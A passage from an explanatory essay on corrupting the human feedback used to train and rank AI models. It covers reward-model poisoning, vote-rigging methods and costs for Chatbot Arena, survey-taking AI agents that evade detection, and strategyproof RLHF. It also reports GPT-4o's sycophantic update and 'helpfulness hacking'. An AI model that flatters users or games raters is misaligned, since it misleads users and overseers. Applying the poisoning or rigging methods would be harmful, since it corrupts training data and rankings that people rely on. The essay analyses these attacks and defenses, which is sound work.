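These models are small by current standards. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference in resistance between reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to conclude much about the largest models. Hillel and colleagues tested part of their attack on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43 percent of the time when prompted. An attacker could therefore get a much stronger model to generate false text to approve, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the result. Commercial developers may also filter user feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

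### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sincere approval can also mislead training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

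OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, the company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the clicks alone.

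OpenAI released the new model after it did well in standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the positive results. The trial couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured success by much the same kind of approval that had caused the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over behavior problems even when user trials go well.

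The usual defenses against manipulation would not have helped, because the accounts were real, nobody coordinated, and the users did like the answers they approved of. Li and colleagues worry about the same failure in another setting, helpfulness hacking, in which a note writer learns to please raters at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI caught its mistake within days because the flattery showed up in conversations on every subject. People would have had much less reason to complain about a model that had learned to be wrong about one company.

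### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor submits a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. The site computes ratings from all the votes, using the same formula that links scores to preferences in a reward model. Rigging these votes can change which model people believe is best, though it doesn't change any model's weights.

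The site's first defense is hiding the models' names, and it is weak. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers that used the words in a reply to identify the model, with more than 95 percent accuracy when the prompts were well chosen. They then simulated an attacker on a copy of the site's records of about 1.7 million votes. The attacker votes only when one of the two models seems to be the target, and most prompts bring up other models.

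| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of places a model moves is a poor measure of the size of the distortion, because the gaps between neighboring models can be uneven. The model in fifth place needed 322 votes to reach fourth and about 2,000 more to reach third.

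Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions, m is the number that the site allows per account, and the other terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. Without any defenses, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is about the $440 needed to build the classifier. The site has never been that open, but the formula shows which defenses matter. Suppose it allowed 100 prompts per account, and each account cost $3, the price of a month's prepaid phone plan. Moving from fifth place to first would then take 2,060 accounts and about $6,600. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at an estimated $2.20, and the bill would rise by about $450,000.

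That last defense is weakest against companies promoting their own models, and they have the best reason to cheat. Such a company can log its model's replies, or mark them in a way only it can detect, and so recognize them without a classifier.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that attackers can raise a target model's ranking by rigging votes between other models. With more than 190 models on the site, the target appears in only about 1 percent of comparisons. But the site estimates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rating. If the target has often beaten model B, for example, extra wins for B make the target's earlier wins count for more. With 20,000 rigged votes, attackers who voted only on the target raised it by about four places on average, while those who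 used every comparison raised it by about ten. Attackers using every comparison raised the target by at least five places even when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attackers' gain by only about one place.

These figures are for an attacker who knows each model's identity. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker used a classifier to guess identities, the average gain was three to five places.

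Min and colleagues also tested defenses. Blocking users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80 percent of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test for users whose preferences looked unusual worked until attackers cast about a fifth of their votes honestly, at which point it caught only about 20 percent of the attackers. Discarding votes that contradicted a clear favorite still left gains of at least six places. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate ratings to expose attackers who imitate the public ranking, but this also misleads honest readers.

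When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, vote limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the rankings. That is mildly reassuring, but one of the two strategies that Min and colleagues used to exploit every comparison was hard to detect with the statistical test, even when no honest votes were mixed in.

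### Whether ordinary raters cheat

A developer could avoid many attackers by choosing the raters instead of letting anyone vote, but the chosen raters might still give false ratings if they knew the results mattered. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* by asking 984 Americans to each rate their trust in 30 news sites. Ten were mainstream, ten were highly partisan and ten published mostly fabricated stories. Half the participants learned at the start that the researchers would share the overall results with Facebook, with the goal of showing more people content from trusted sites.

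This knowledge made the ratings slightly more polarized but no worse at separating mainstream sites from the rest. Both groups trusted mainstream sites far more, and their ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

The result is encouraging for panels of invited raters, but it applies less to Community Notes, where people volunteer and mostly choose which notes to rate, so those who care most about an outcome are the most likely to take part. The stakes were also low, since participants were rating whole news sites in a ten-minute survey and may have doubted that Facebook would act on it. Someone rating a damaging note about their candidate a week before an election has a stronger reason to cheat.

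Epstein and colleagues argue that inviting raters largely prevents coordinated attacks, because many of the attackers would have to be invited. X's check against solicited ratings relies on the same idea.

### AI agents posing as raters

Inviting raters helps only if they are who they appear to be. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and education. The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. With an added instruction, it could also push a poll toward a chosen result.

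An AI agent can pass a survey more easily than it can join the panel that receives it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that companies such as Prolific, which recruits people for research, verify identities and track each account's behavior over time. An agent would need a believable history and would have to avoid looking like other agents. One author works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction between passing a survey and joining a panel is sound.

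Estimates of how many AI agents are already taking surveys differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a preprint funded by Prolific, which found text that a person probably hadn't written in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16 percent of responses from a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check Prolific's detection tool.

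*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it also includes 211 people tested in person. Only 2.4 percent of them failed any of the five most effective tests, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, between 9 and 20 percent on five other platforms, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text from a chatbot. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

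Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the tests. One designer with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that always escaped detection, but it was slow and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reason that nobody could make money this way. That deters people who want the payment, but someone who wants to change the result would accept the loss. A thousand false responses would cost them about $5,200 after subtracting the payments, if they could get a thousand accounts past the platform's identity checks.

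Respondents can distort results without being told to. In the same survey, those who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did. On Mechanical Turk, removing those who failed lowered the average rating from 2.33 to 1.22. Agents built on similar models may share the same biases, in which case their errors will not cancel out.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that attacking a single note on Community Notes costs $30.50. Nearly all of that goes to phone plans, so using agents would save an attacker little. Agents would be more useful for giving new accounts a believable history of ratings.

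### Training methods that discourage lying

Another defense is to combine ratings so that raters gain nothing by lying. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different raters' preferences are not strategyproof.

In one example, two raters judge answers A and B. The first values A at 0.5 and B at 0.75, while the second values A at 0.5 and B at 0. If both are honest, training favors A, which has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike the quality that the second rater values in A. That lowers the first rater's reported value for A to 0, so B, the answer they prefer, wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In the worst case, a single such rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

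However, making a method fully strategyproof can make the resulting model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can produce a model k times worse than the best possible one, however much data it has. The proof uses a theorem about voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, the model could achieve only a tenth of the best possible value. This worst case arises when the raters disagree sharply, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

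They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as brevity or detail, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. If each rater supplies n ratings and there are d features, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many ratings halve it. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly

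√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the rated examples cover the possible answers.

The second term makes the method poorly suited to a large crowd. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many ratings to keep that term from growing, so the total rises eightfold. A company with 20 full-time raters might be able to collect enough ratings, but Community Notes would need an enormous number from every contributor. The term applies even when all the raters agree and nobody has a reason to lie.

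The guarantee also assumes that each rater's preferences are a simple weighted sum of known features, and that training can adjust each feature independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for a language model, and the main evidence for the guarantee is mathematical proof rather than results from a trained model. Because the method relies on medians, an attacker whose Sybil accounts outnumber the honest raters could still control it. The method is also designed to satisfy the raters, so if they sincerely share a false belief, it will train the model to repeat it.

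### Market prices and Community Notes as training labels

None of these experiments trained a model on manipulated market prices or Community Notes ratings, so applying their results to either takes some inference.

The closest match is RLCF, which also trains a reward model on human ratings and then uses it to train a model that writes notes. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the reward model would be the easier of the two to corrupt and that tests on ordinary notes would not reveal the corruption. But attacking RLCF should be harder, because the attacker would have to change how the reward model predicts that several types of user will respond, while Rando and Tramèr's attacker only had to reverse individual choices. On the other hand, Community Notes contributors can write notes as well as rate them, so they can put a falsehood into the data in their own words, much like the attackers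 in Hillel and colleagues' most successful test. They would still need ratings that looked like agreement between camps.

Market prices lack some of this protection. Levy's method rewards the model by comparing its forecast directly with the recorded price, so there is no separate reward model in which a small distortion might get lost. Corrupted feedback also had a large effect on Hillel and colleagues' two-choice questions but mostly little effect on their open-ended ones, and a probability forecast is closer to the two-choice kind. Both differences suggest that a model could learn from a false price more readily than from a false rating. But the experiments reversed choices outright, whereas a manipulated price might move a label only from 60 to 65 percent, and a shift that small could be lost among ordinary training errors.

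A developer could test this cheaply, without touching a live market, by training one small model on recorded prices and another on the same data with the price of every question about one company raised by five points. The developer would then compare the two models' forecasts on new questions about that company. Repeating the test with only some of those prices altered would show how many honest prices on a topic are needed to protect the model.
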